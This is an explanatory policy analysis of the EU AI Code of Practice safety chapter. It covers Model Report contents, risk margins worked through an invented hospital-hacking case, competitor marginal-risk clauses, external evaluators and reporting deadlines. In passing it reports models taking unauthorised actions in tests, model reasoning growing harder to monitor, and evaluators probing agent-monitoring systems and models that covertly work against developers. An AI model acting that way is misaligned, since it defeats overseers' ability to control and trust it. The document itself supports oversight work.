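A company can use the accuracy of its past predictions to help set its margin. If outside users got much more out of its last model than its own testers had, it can measure the difference and adjust the new model's score accordingly. A company that has never checked its old predictions lacks this figure and should probably allow a wider margin.

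A company can apply the margin by raising the model's measured score or by lowering the limit. The two methods can have the same effect, but the company should state in the Model Report which one it used. Otherwise an official cannot tell whether a score of 21% already includes the margin.

### Risk with and without safeguards

Under point 1(d) of Measure 7.3, the Signatory must compare the systemic risks "with safety and security mitigations implemented and with the model fully elicited". The text does not state that the fully elicited model must have its safeguards removed, but the comparison would have little point otherwise. An official can use the comparison to see how much of the safety comes from the model's limits and how much from its safeguards.

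The evidence a company needs depends on whether the fully elicited model is dangerous. If the model cannot do anything dangerous, the company can justify its release by pointing to the tests, and weaknesses in its filters matter less. Otherwise, the whole case depends on the filters, refusals and monitoring. Appendix 3.3 requires the company to test its safeguards more broadly and deeply the more its conclusion depends on them. These tests must include attacks such as jailbreaking (prompting a model in ways that get round its refusals) and fine-tuning attacks. The company must consider whether its safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has defeated them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change.

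Point 2 of Measure 7.3 requires the Signatory to describe all its safeguards, explain how they meet the standard in Measure 5.1, and state their limitations. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, given how the Signatory releases the model. The release method matters because a filter on the Signatory's servers can block dangerous requests, but it does nothing once people can download the model and run it themselves.

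The Code's example of a limitation is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make future instances harder to spot. The model may learn to avoid only those examples, so testers who look for them find nothing even though the behaviour remains. An entry that lists only strengths would therefore be incomplete, and an official should be suspicious of it.

### An invented cyber case

Suppose a company wants to release a model that is good at programming. In its risk scenario, criminal groups use the model to break into a hospital's network, which they currently lack the skill to do. They then lock the hospital's systems and demand a ransom.

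The company removes the model's safeguards, gives it the company's best tools and prompts, and has it attack 100 different simulated hospital networks once each. The model takes control of 14. The company then asks testers to try to get the release version, with its safeguards on, to help with an attack. They succeed in five of 500 attempts, or 1%.

The risk model multiplies four factors, and the margin column applies two allowances. The company raises the takeover rate by half because outside users got about 1.5 times as much out of its previous model as its testers had. It also doubles the rate at which people defeat the safeguards, to allow for new jailbreaks, but it has no measurement to support that figure.

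| Factor | Best estimate | With margin |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that try in a year | 100 | 100 |
| Share that get past the safeguards | 1% | 2% |
| Share of those that take control of a real network | 7% | 10.5% |
| Share of takeovers that seriously disrupt care | 25% | 25% |
| Expected serious attacks per year | 0.0175 | 0.0525 |

The 7% is half the simulated score, because real hospitals have staff who might notice an intruder. The company estimates that each serious attack would cause EUR 10 million to 50 million in damage and possibly deaths.

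Its Framework has three cyber tiers. A model that takes over fewer than 10% of the simulated networks is in Tier 1 and needs no special safeguards. A model between 10% and 50% is in Tier 2, and the company may release it only if the chance of an additional serious attack stays below 10% a year. A model above 50% is in Tier 3, and the company will not release it. This model scores 14%, or 21% with the margin, so it is in Tier 2 either way. With the margin, the chance of at least one additional serious attack in a year is about 5%, so the company concludes that the risk is acceptable.

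For the comparison in point 1(d), the company repeats the calculation without safeguards. Its best estimate is then 1.75 serious attacks a year, a hundred times the estimate with safeguards. The case for release therefore depends almost entirely on the safeguards, and Appendix 3.3 calls for thorough tests of them.

### Where the argument breaks

The 1% figure is the weak point because the testers measured the share of *attempts* that got past the safeguards, while the risk model requires the share of *groups* that do, and a criminal group can try more than once. If a group makes 100 attempts, each with an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Putting 63% into the best-estimate column gives about 1.1 serious attacks a year and about a 67% chance of at least one, far above the company's own limit of 10%.

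The test results and the multiplication are still correct, but the company has no evidence for one step and has used a number that measures something else instead of that evidence. The safety margin doesn't fix this, because doubling 1% to 2% accounts for better jailbreaks but not for persistence.

The real figure may be lower than 63%, because repeated attempts by one group are not independent and the company may notice them and close the account. But the company would have to show this. For example, it could give teams with the same skills as the criminals two weeks each to defeat the safeguards, with its monitoring switched on. Even if every team failed, it would need 74 teams to establish with 95% confidence that the true success rate is low enough, keeping the margin on the takeover rate. Few companies would run that many. The company might do better to offer the strongest hacking abilities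 only to vetted customers, a safeguard listed in Measure 5.1, and then estimate how many of the 100 groups could still get access.

Other steps could also be challenged. The number of groups and the share of takeovers that disrupt care are judgements, and a further doubling of either would raise the chance of an attack from 5% to almost exactly 10%. If the company also let customers fine-tune the model, jailbreak tests alone would not cover fine-tuning, which Appendix 3.3 specifically mentions.

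The gap was easy to find because the company gave numbers. It could instead have written "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", one of the formats in Measure 3.4, but an official would then have had much less to check. Numbers arguably give a false impression of precision when several of the inputs are guesses, but a company that writes down its guesses lets others correct them.

The second part of Measure 7.2, on when the justification would no longer hold, is most useful if each condition matches an assumption in the argument. For this model, the company might list:

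- a public jailbreak that works in more than 2% of attempts
- a later test in which the model takes over more than 21% of the simulated networks
- a decision to offer fine-tuning to ordinary customers
- an attack on a hospital in which investigators find that the attackers used the model.

A condition such as "a significant change in the threat landscape" would add little, because nobody could tell when it had occurred. The wording matters because a condition that is met is grounds for updating the Model Report.

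The Code does not specify what the third part, the account of the decision, should contain, apart from the influence of outsiders. A helpful account would name the people or body that approved the release, list the estimates they saw, and record any disagreement. An official would want to know, for example, if the company's security team had objected to the 1% figure and been overruled.

### Who sets the pass mark?

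The company in this example chose the 10% limit itself. Martino Lena (2026) objects to this kind of discretion in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, published by Tech Policy Press. She accepts that the chapter requires companies to justify their criteria for accepting risk, but argues that it lets them decide what counts as an adequate justification and how much justification to give. A company can then meet the requirements while disclosing little.

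Her examples come from public documents. OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested the capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model, assuming the model could have done the tasks it declined. The company in the invented virology test counted them as wrong answers. OpenAI's choice is more cautious, and Martino Lena calls it defensible, but she points out that OpenAI doesn't identify it in the system card as a choice about which error to prefer. OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's underlying alignment (how far its aims match what people intend). Better science could measure the loss of monitoring more accurately, but it would not settle how much loss is acceptable.

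The Code limits this discretion. A company must set tiers for the four specified risks, and because the tiers must be measurable, an official can check whether a model has reached one. The company must justify the tiers in its Framework, which it must confirm at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. If it later moves a limit, it must record how and why in a changelog. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so the AI Office could argue that a very lenient tier falls short of the Code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the chapter sets a minimum standard far beyond current industry practice.

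These limits make it hard for companies to hide their grading or change it afterwards, but they don't set the pass mark. With a limit of 1% a year instead of 10%, the invented company would have failed its own test on the same evidence, even before anyone noticed the gap. Both percentages are measurable, and a company could respectably justify either. Requiring at least one tier that the model has not reached doesn't solve this, because the company can set that tier as high as it likes. So the objection is largely right about the level of risk a company accepts, but much weaker about the evidence that a model is below that level.

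Martino Lena doesn't want the regulator to set fixed safety standards because she thinks that is overly optimistic given how fast the technology moves. She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's development where companies have to make value judgements. Each company would then state what it decided at each point and on what principles. The Office could not determine from these statements whether 10% is too high. But if four companies used 1% and a fifth used 10%, it would have a good reason to ask the fifth to explain. Comparing companies this way would be more useful than reading each justification in isolation.

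### When a competitor's model is already dangerous

A company may also change its standard for acceptable risk in response to its competitors. Some safety frameworks contain a "marginal-risk" clause, which lets a company relax its safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. The reasoning is that the danger already exists, so another such model adds little risk.

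*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined these clauses for GovAI. At least six of the thirteen organisations that had published a safety framework by October 2025 referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft's framework only mentioned comparing a model with currently available tools, including open models, while OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set specific conditions. OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if it had rigorously confirmed that another developer's system had dangerous capabilities without comparable protection. It also had to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's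 policy of May 2025, since replaced, allowed lower safeguards where its own contribution to the risk would be small, and committed the company to press the US government for regulation.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can establish what these clauses require. A company would have to know how capable a competitor's model is, although it may be unsure about its own, and what safeguards the competitor uses, which may be secret. Even with perfect information, the total risk stays the same only under certain conditions. For misuse, criminals would have to know about the other model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. For accidents, such as harmful health advice, the risk probably grows with the number of users. For loss of control, a second dangerous model could roughly double the chance of a disaster.

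In the invented hospital case, the reasoning can fail even if most criminal groups switch to a competitor's model. Suppose that a competitor releases an equally capable model without safeguards, and 90 of the 100 groups switch to it. The other ten know only the first company's model. If that company drops its safeguards, those ten groups would cause an expected 0.175 serious attacks a year (10 × 7% × 25%). The chance of at least one serious attack in a year would be about 16%, which is above the company's limit even before any safety margin is added.

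The Code doesn't directly address these clauses. Its exemption from the security Commitment depends on a comparison with models that anyone can download, including other companies' models. But Williams and colleagues, including one of the vice-chairs who drafted the chapter, found it less clear whether a company may make such a comparison for its safety mitigations. Measure 4.1 suggests it may not, because the risks "stemming from the model" must be acceptable, and a competitor's recklessness does not reduce them. A company could reply that it sets its own acceptance criteria and may take the competitor's model into account in them, but it would then have to justify this in its Framework.

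The AI Office discussed marginal-risk clauses on 17 July 2026 at the fourth meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, where the Office and the companies that signed the Code discuss how to apply it. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the Office stressed that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Digital Magazin, a German trade publication, dates the Commission's report on the meeting to 3 August and describes the conditions as strict requirements for evidence and procedure.

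Two CADE articles differ on what the clauses allow. The first describes a provider that changes its safety approach because competitors are releasing capable but potentially unsafe models. *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes a provider that advances its own models' capabilities for the same reason. Relaxing a filter on an existing model is quite different from building a more powerful one, but Measure 4.2 covers both because it applies to development as well as release.

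Digital Magazin adds that a provider must document which competing model it is using for comparison and which checks it will still carry out. Neither CADE article mentions this, so it may be the publication's own interpretation. The requirement would still be sensible, because an official cannot assess a claim about marginal risk without knowing which model the company is using for comparison. Digital Magazin also reports that the Office has not yet presented a final method for deciding whether a competitor's model is less safe.

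The Office therefore accepts that these clauses may have a place in a Framework, but it does not define "exceptional circumstances". A Signatory that relied on such a clause would have to include it in the detailed justification under Measure 7.2, because the clause would be part of its reason for accepting the risk. The conditions under which the justification stops holding should then include changes to the competitor's model. If the competitor added strong safeguards or withdrew the model, the Signatory would lose its reason for having weaker safeguards.

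## What must the report say about outside evaluators?

Appendix 3.5 requires a Signatory to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test a model, in addition to testing it itself. The Model Report must then cover who the evaluators were, what the company gave them and how their findings affected the decision to release. Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on drafts of the Code, wrote in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that this addresses long-standing concerns about companies evaluating their own models.

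The duty has two exceptions:

1. The model counts as similarly safe or safer, meaning that it adds no material risk compared with an accepted reference model.
2. The company failed to appoint a qualified evaluator, although it searched early ("such as through a public call open for 20 business days") and promptly notified the evaluators it had identified.

A company that relies on a failed search must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

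The outside tests must take place "with regards to the systemic risk". Companies analyse each risk separately under the chapter, so this seems to mean that each risk needs an outside evaluator. One organisation could cover several risks if it had the expertise, but expertise in hacking doesn't qualify an evaluator to test a model on virology.

### Who counts as independent?

The glossary defines an "independent external" party as a person or organisation with no financial, operational or management dependence on the Signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. The party must also be free from the Signatory's control in reaching its conclusions, including through contractual safeguards and suitable conflict-of-interest policies. To be adequately qualified, an evaluator must also:

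- have significant expertise in the risk, and skill and experience in evaluating models
- have appropriate information security, both internally and externally
- have agreed to protect commercially confidential information, if it needs access to any.

The Code doesn't explain how much money amounts to financial dependence. A fee for one evaluation probably doesn't if the evaluator has plenty of other income, while a small firm that gets most of its income from one AI company probably is dependent on it. Other cases are harder to judge. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first "embedded" evaluator, meaning one that works inside the company, with Accenture's AI business Faculty leading the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for this work directly, and Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business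 group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A firm of Accenture's size hardly needs Anthropic's fees to survive, but it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The Code's definition does not clearly require this.

Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators that hold its shares or receive funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. It is unclear how this fits with paying Accenture, unless Anthropic distinguishes fees for work from funding. Nonprofits can avoid the question by raising money elsewhere, as METR did when it reported funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

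The security criterion matters because an evaluator with access to several companies' unreleased models is an attractive target for attackers. METR (2026) sorts its information into six confidentiality levels and restricts the most sensitive to small groups. It still disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. The Code requires appropriate protocols, not the absence of past incidents, so incidents like these alone should not disqualify an evaluator.

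### What goes into the Model Report

| What the company provides | Measure |
|---|---|
| Whether and how the outside evaluators' input informed the decision to proceed | 7.2, point 3 |
| The access and other resources it gave to its own teams and to outside evaluators | 7.3, point 1(g) |
| Any available reports by outside evaluators and outside security reviewers | 7.4, point 1 |
| If no outside evaluator took part, how it meets the conditions for an exception | 7.4, point 2 |
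| If at least one took part, why it chose that evaluator, based on the qualification criteria | 7.4, point 3 |

The three qualification criteria cover expertise, security and confidentiality, but not independence. A company could therefore fully explain its choice of evaluator without mentioning that the two sell products jointly, so an official who wants to know about such ties would have to ask.

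The requirement to justify having no outside evaluator has a similar gap, because it applies only if no outside evaluator took part at all. If the Code is read as requiring an outside evaluator for each risk, a company that had outsiders test hacking but not manipulation would still have to meet one of the exceptions for manipulation. But Measure 7.4 does not explicitly require the company to explain the omission. A list of risks with the evaluator for each would reveal it.

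Under point 1(g), the company itself normally describes the evaluators' access, but it can instead arrange for them to send this information directly to the AI Office when it submits the Model Report. An evaluator could then tell officials that it had four days, or that the company refused its request for a version without safeguards, and the company could not soften the wording. However, the company chooses between the two routes, and a company that gave poor access has an obvious reason to write the account itself. The direct route also covers only access and resources, so it does not guarantee that the evaluator's findings reach the Office unedited.

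**Evaluators' reports.** A company must supply any available reports from its outside evaluators, for example by linking to them, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. It must do so in a way that lets the evaluators keep control over the publication of their findings. Including a report does not imply that the company agrees with it, which makes it easier to include a critical one.

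The wording on publication limits what a company has to hand over, but it does not clearly give evaluators a right to publish. In practice, they may have less control over publication than the wording implies. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and it disclosed at the top of its public post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. A company can waive its own non-disclosure agreement with an evaluator, so the agreement is a poor reason for withholding findings from the AI Office. An official should check whether the attached report is the evaluator's own text or a version the company approved.

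**Samples from outside tests.** A company's duty to supply random samples seems to extend to external evaluations. But Appendix 3.5 bars the company from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' express permission, because a company that watched the tests could prepare for them next time. The Code doesn't reconcile the two rules. The simplest solution would be for the evaluator to choose the samples, then either permit the company to include them or send them directly to the Office.

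Measure 7.4 also covers outside security reviews. Appendix 4.5 calls for these only where the company's internal expertise is inadequate, so some Model Reports may properly contain none.

### What evaluators should get

Appendix 3.4 sets out what evaluation teams need, and it applies to the company's own staff and outsiders alike. A team should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. The Code suggests qualifications such as a doctorate or equivalent research experience, having designed a widely used evaluation method, or three years' work in a relevant field. The company then owes the team:

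- *access* to the model, including, as appropriate, its internal workings, its written-out reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards
- *information*, such as the system prompt, relevant training data and past results
- *time* to design or adapt the tests, fix faults in them, run them and analyse the results, for which "at least 20 business days" is appropriate in most cases
- *computing power, staff and engineering support*, including enough to find the software faults and refusals that would make a score too low.

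Point 1(g) covers both internal and external teams, so an official can compare them. If the company's own testers had an unrestricted version for ten weeks and the external team had the release version for five days, a low score from the external team means little.

The Code requires "adequate" access but doesn't say how deep that access should be. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access and links them to the standards in the glossary's definition of "appropriate".

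| Level | Access to the model | Information | Standard in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send it prompts and read the outputs | Minimal, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | Best practice | A minor update, or low risk |
| 2 | See some internals, such as the probability of each word, and fine-tune it on the evaluator's data | Substantial, such as the methods and sample sizes of internal tests | State of the art | A significant jump in capabilities |
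| 3 | Full access to internals, and any kind of fine-tuning | Comprehensive, such as full internal reports and red-teaming transcripts | More innovative | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

Deeper access can greatly reduce the testing needed. An evaluator who can only send prompts may need hundreds of attempts to see a rare dangerous answer once, while one who can see the model's probabilities can directly calculate how often a short, known answer would appear. But those probabilities can also help an outsider reconstruct parts of the model's design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage such risks by keeping the model on their own servers or bringing evaluators on site, and the Code requires suitable security measures. Outsiders who could access unreleased parameters must also pass the background checks in Appendix 4.4.

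On this scale, METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol itself was level 1, because METR could only send prompts and read outputs, even with raw reasoning and a "railfree" version. OpenAI also gave METR answers to a questionnaire about risk, so the information METR received may have gone beyond the minimum. Appendix 3.4 names several kinds of internal access that belong to levels 2 and 3, but calls for them only "as appropriate", so a company can argue that level 1 is enough for a given test. It should make that argument in the Model Report.

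Charnock and colleagues describe the 20 business days as a requirement, but the Code gives the figure only as an example of what is appropriate. The period also covers designing the tests, so a company might count days when evaluators were preparing and did not yet have the model, though that would leave them little time to rerun anything that went wrong. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the model may change so much in 20 business days that the evaluators end up testing something quite different from what the company releases.

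### Access after release

Measure 3.5 (not to be confused with Appendix 3.5) covers outside access once the model is on the market. A company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer for the risk in question. It must also give them the models' written-out reasoning, where it exists. The company must publish its criteria for selecting applicants.

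These evaluators have clearer protection than those who test before release. The company may not retaliate against them, legally or technically, for their testing or for publishing what they find, as long as they follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing personal data. It may not delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of a finding, unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary. Appendix 3.5 has no such limit for evaluators who test before release, although a critical finding matters more then because the company can still hold the model back.

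Measure 7.4 does not mention reports from the post-release evaluators. Their findings would reach the Model Report mainly through an update, if those findings undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risk.

### What evaluators actually got in 2025 and 2026

Published test periods have been much shorter than 20 business days. Most of the figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a collection by the blogger miclchen that draws on system cards and other published accounts. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, CAISI is its American counterpart, and Apollo Research is a private evaluator.

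| Model and release date | Evaluator | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |

All four rows concern Anthropic, but this does not show that Anthropic is worse than its competitors, because a company that publishes no dates cannot appear in the table. The periods also predate the Commission's enforcement powers. Still, three working days is 15% of the period the Code gives as an example. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators with three weeks or less to find mostly obvious weaknesses, because that is usually too little time to build new tests or rerun failed ones.

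Some evaluators have had deeper access than these periods suggest. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that by September 2025 Anthropic had given government researchers models at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), published in September, found that most outside evaluations had not included access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard to judge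 whether internal safeguards are good enough.

Companies can also withdraw access. According to Ticong, who cites the Financial Times, Anthropic did not let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. A few weeks earlier, UK AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs, 17 of them by the previous Mythos model, but nobody has established that this was the reason. Mythos 5.1 was available only to selected US organisations, but the generally available Claude Fable 5.1 runs on the same underlying model. If Anthropic sells Fable in the EU, its Model Report might have to cover both as versions of one model. Refusing one evaluator would not breach Appendix 3.5 if another qualified evaluator had done the work.

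*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that outside evaluators face implicit pressure to avoid findings that could lose them access to the next model. METR's record is some evidence against this. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly concluded that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse. Anthropic still had METR test Claude Opus 5.5 before its September release. But METR is well known and well funded, and a new evaluator with one client might reasonably be more cautious.

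### The embedded-evaluator pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to bring independent evaluators inside their companies, with access similar to an employee's. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes the pledges as a response to mounting public and political pressure, and argues that independent evaluation still relies on the goodwill of a few very valuable companies. Later that month both companies signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported.

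Anthropic's agreement with METR is the closer of the two to the original promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that six METR staff had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

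OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November:

- *Apollo Research* has six people working inside the company for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers.
- *METR* is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions.
- *Transluce* has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
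- *Goodfire* is studying models' internal workings, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but argues that it falls short of employee-level access. The engagements are short, the evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. None of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

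These agreements would meet only part of Appendix 3.5. OpenAI's agreements all concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, which is relevant to loss of control. None covers biological weapons, hacking or manipulation. Transluce is assessing tests rather than running its own evaluation of a model's risks, and Goodfire's work looks more like a research contract than an outside check. SecureBio's need for approval is also hard to reconcile with the Code's assumption that evaluators control their own publications. However, embedded evaluators can see models still in training and models that a company never sells. Papadatos points out that the Code does not cover models used only for internal AI research, so the voluntary pledges go further there.

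### Could a company claim that it found nobody?

The exception for a failed search depends on the company failing to "appoint" an evaluator, and the company's own terms can cause that failure. The company might offer only five days of access, insist on approving every publication or pay very little. Qualified evaluators would then decline, and the company could truthfully report that it had appointed nobody. The Code sets no test of whether the company's terms were reasonable, and it leaves the company to judge whether each applicant's expertise and security are adequate.

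Signatories may also have genuine reasons for failing to meet the requirement. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that the small number of qualified assessors may limit how far they can comply. Demand for assessors will also rise if several companies release models in the same month.

The word "early" is the main safeguard in this exception. The Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises the exception as covering companies that cannot secure evaluators "after reasonable efforts", but a search can be thorough and still start too late. A public call of 20 business days followed by 20 business days of testing takes eight weeks, not counting the time needed to read applications, sign a contract and run background checks. A company that opened its call a month before release could not have expected to finish in time. Officials can easily check whether a company started early enough by comparing the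 date of the call with the planned release date.

A company's claim that nobody could test for a risk is more believable for some risks than for others. METR, Apollo and SecureBio have all worked with leading developers, so a large company would struggle to show this for loss of control or biological risk. It could more easily make the claim for manipulation, which none of the engagements described here covers, or for an unusual risk it identified itself. A small company with little money might also have real difficulty finding an evaluator, and the Code lets it ask the AI Office for support.

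A company that uses the exception must take the "potential additional uncertainty" into account, presumably by widening its safety margin, but no minimum applies. Suppose the company in the invented hospital case had no outside evaluator and raised the expected number of attacks by a third to compensate. The yearly chance of a serious attack would rise from about 5% to about 7%, still under the company's limit. The company would release the model, having saved the evaluator's fee and the time. But an outside evaluator might well have noticed that the company had confused attempts with groups, an error far larger than the wider margin.

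The exception would be harder to abuse if the AI Office expected a company's justification under Measure 7.4 to include the text and dates of its call for evaluators; the access, time and pay it offered; and the name of every evaluator it approached or rejected, with the reason. Officials could then check the company's account with those evaluators.

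## When is the report due, and when must it be updated?

Under Measure 7.7, a Signatory gives the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. The report may arrive on the day of release, and the company doesn't have to wait for a reply before release. Officials may therefore still be reviewing the report after customers have started using the model.

The AI Office should know that the model exists before the report is due, because a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that its training will pass the 10²⁵ threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider should estimate the computation before the main training run starts, since it has to reserve the chips by then. The notification mainly contains that estimate and the method behind it,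 but it can give officials months to ask questions. The guidelines also encourage informal contact during training.

### The interim report

A company may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report "without delay" and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report contains only the reasons for proceeding (Measure 7.2) and the changes to the wider risk landscape (Measure 7.5).

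For up to three weeks, officials may therefore have the company's conclusion without most of the evidence. The test results, samples, description of the safeguards and outside evaluators' reports all fall under Measures 7.3 and 7.4, which the interim report can leave out. In the invented hospital case, the interim report might give the 5% yearly chance of a serious attack and the safety margin behind it. The account of the jailbreak test, which would show that the testers counted attempts instead of groups, could come three weeks after release. However, the justification has to be "detailed", so an official could fairly ask for enough of the reasoning to follow each step.

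The company must complete the full risk assessment before release, so it cannot use the extra weeks to finish its tests. Commitment 7 also requires it to create the report before release. On a strict reading, then, the company can delay only the report's delivery. The drafters may have intended a looser rule, since a company with a finished report has little reason to hold it back.

### What obliges an update

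Under Measure 7.6, a Signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risk. The Measure gives five examples:

1. One of the conditions that the company itself listed under Measure 7.2 has come about.
2. The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed or will change materially, for example through further training, new tools or more computing time per answer.
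3. The model's use, or the way that firms build it into products, has changed or will change materially.
4. A serious incident or near miss has occurred with the model or a similar one.
5. Better test methods, or new doubts about the old tests, suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate.

Some of these grounds can arise outside the company. The glossary in the European Commission's text of the chapter defines a "similar model" by its assumed capabilities, propensities and affordances, regardless of who made it. A near miss involving a competitor's similar model can therefore oblige a Signatory to revisit its own report. A better test can do the same. If a new prompting method raised the invented virology score from 50% to 65%, the company would have to re-examine the model even though it had not changed it.

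Each update is based on a full risk assessment, though the company may reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. The new version updates the information under Measures 7.1 to 7.5 and adds a changelog with a version number, a date and the reasons for the update. The company must give the AI Office access to the new version within five business days of confirming the update. An update is confirmed once the company has obtained the approvals that its own governance procedures require.

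If a company changes its model in a way that requires an updated report, it must finish the assessment and the report update before it makes the change available. It can test first because it chooses when to release a change such as a new tool, whereas it can't control when someone discovers a jailbreak. Without this rule, a company could release a model with limited abilities and a careful report, then add dangerous abilities a month later before assessing them.

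These changes can be large, because the Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model. A heavily retrained version with a new name may therefore need only an update to the existing report. A report on a new model must reach the Office by release, while an update must be complete by then but can arrive a few days later.

A Signatory must send an updated report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market, even if nothing has undermined the justification. These updates can catch gradual changes in a model. Suppose the company in the hospital case retrains its model a little every two weeks, and each round adds one percentage point to the 14% hacking score. No single round looks material, but after ten rounds the score is 24%.

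The company doesn't have to send a six-monthly update if:

- the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report or update
- it will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk the company identified.

The exception for an upcoming model depends on a planned launch, which may be delayed. The Measure does not cover delays, but the sensible reading is that the update becomes due once the launch is a month or more away.

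### A release on Monday 1 March 2027

Suppose the company in the hospital case releases its model on Monday 1 March 2027. The table counts Monday to Friday as business days.

| Date in 2027 | What the company must have done | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 15 February | Confirmed its Framework, at the latest | 1.1 |
| Monday 22 February | Given the AI Office access to the Framework, if it confirmed it on 15 February | 1.4 |
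| Monday 1 March | Sent the full Model Report or an interim report | 7.7 |
| Monday 22 March | Sent the full report, if it sent an interim report on 1 March | 7.7 |
| Around Wednesday 1 September | Sent a six-monthly update | 7.6 |

The company will often have to confirm its Framework well before 15 February, because it must also do so within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model. For example, a company that notified the Commission on 15 June 2026, before training began, would have had to confirm its Framework by 13 July 2026.

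The September date is approximate because the Measure does not specify when the six months start. A company that sent its full report on 22 March could argue for 22 September, though counting from the release would be safer.

Now suppose the company wants to let the model run programs unattended for days at a time, starting on Monday 14 June. In new tests with this tool, the model takes over 24 of the 100 simulated hospital networks. The company owes an update on two grounds: the model's affordances have changed, and its score has passed 21%, one of the conditions that the company had listed. With the same risk model and the same margins as before, the yearly chance of a serious attack rises from about 5% to about 9%, just under the company's limit of 10%. (Both figures still contain the confusion between attempts and groups, so the true risk could be far higher.)

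The company must finish this work before 14 June. If it gives outside evaluators 20 business days, they have to start by mid-May. If it then confirms the update on Friday 11 June, the AI Office must have it by Friday 18 June, four days after customers get the tool. The company can also delay an update by up to 15 business days if it provides an interim report, so the full version could arrive as late as 9 July.

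The company no longer has to submit an update on 1 September, because six months from 18 June is 18 December. If it plans to launch a more capable model on 10 January 2028, it can skip the December update as well.

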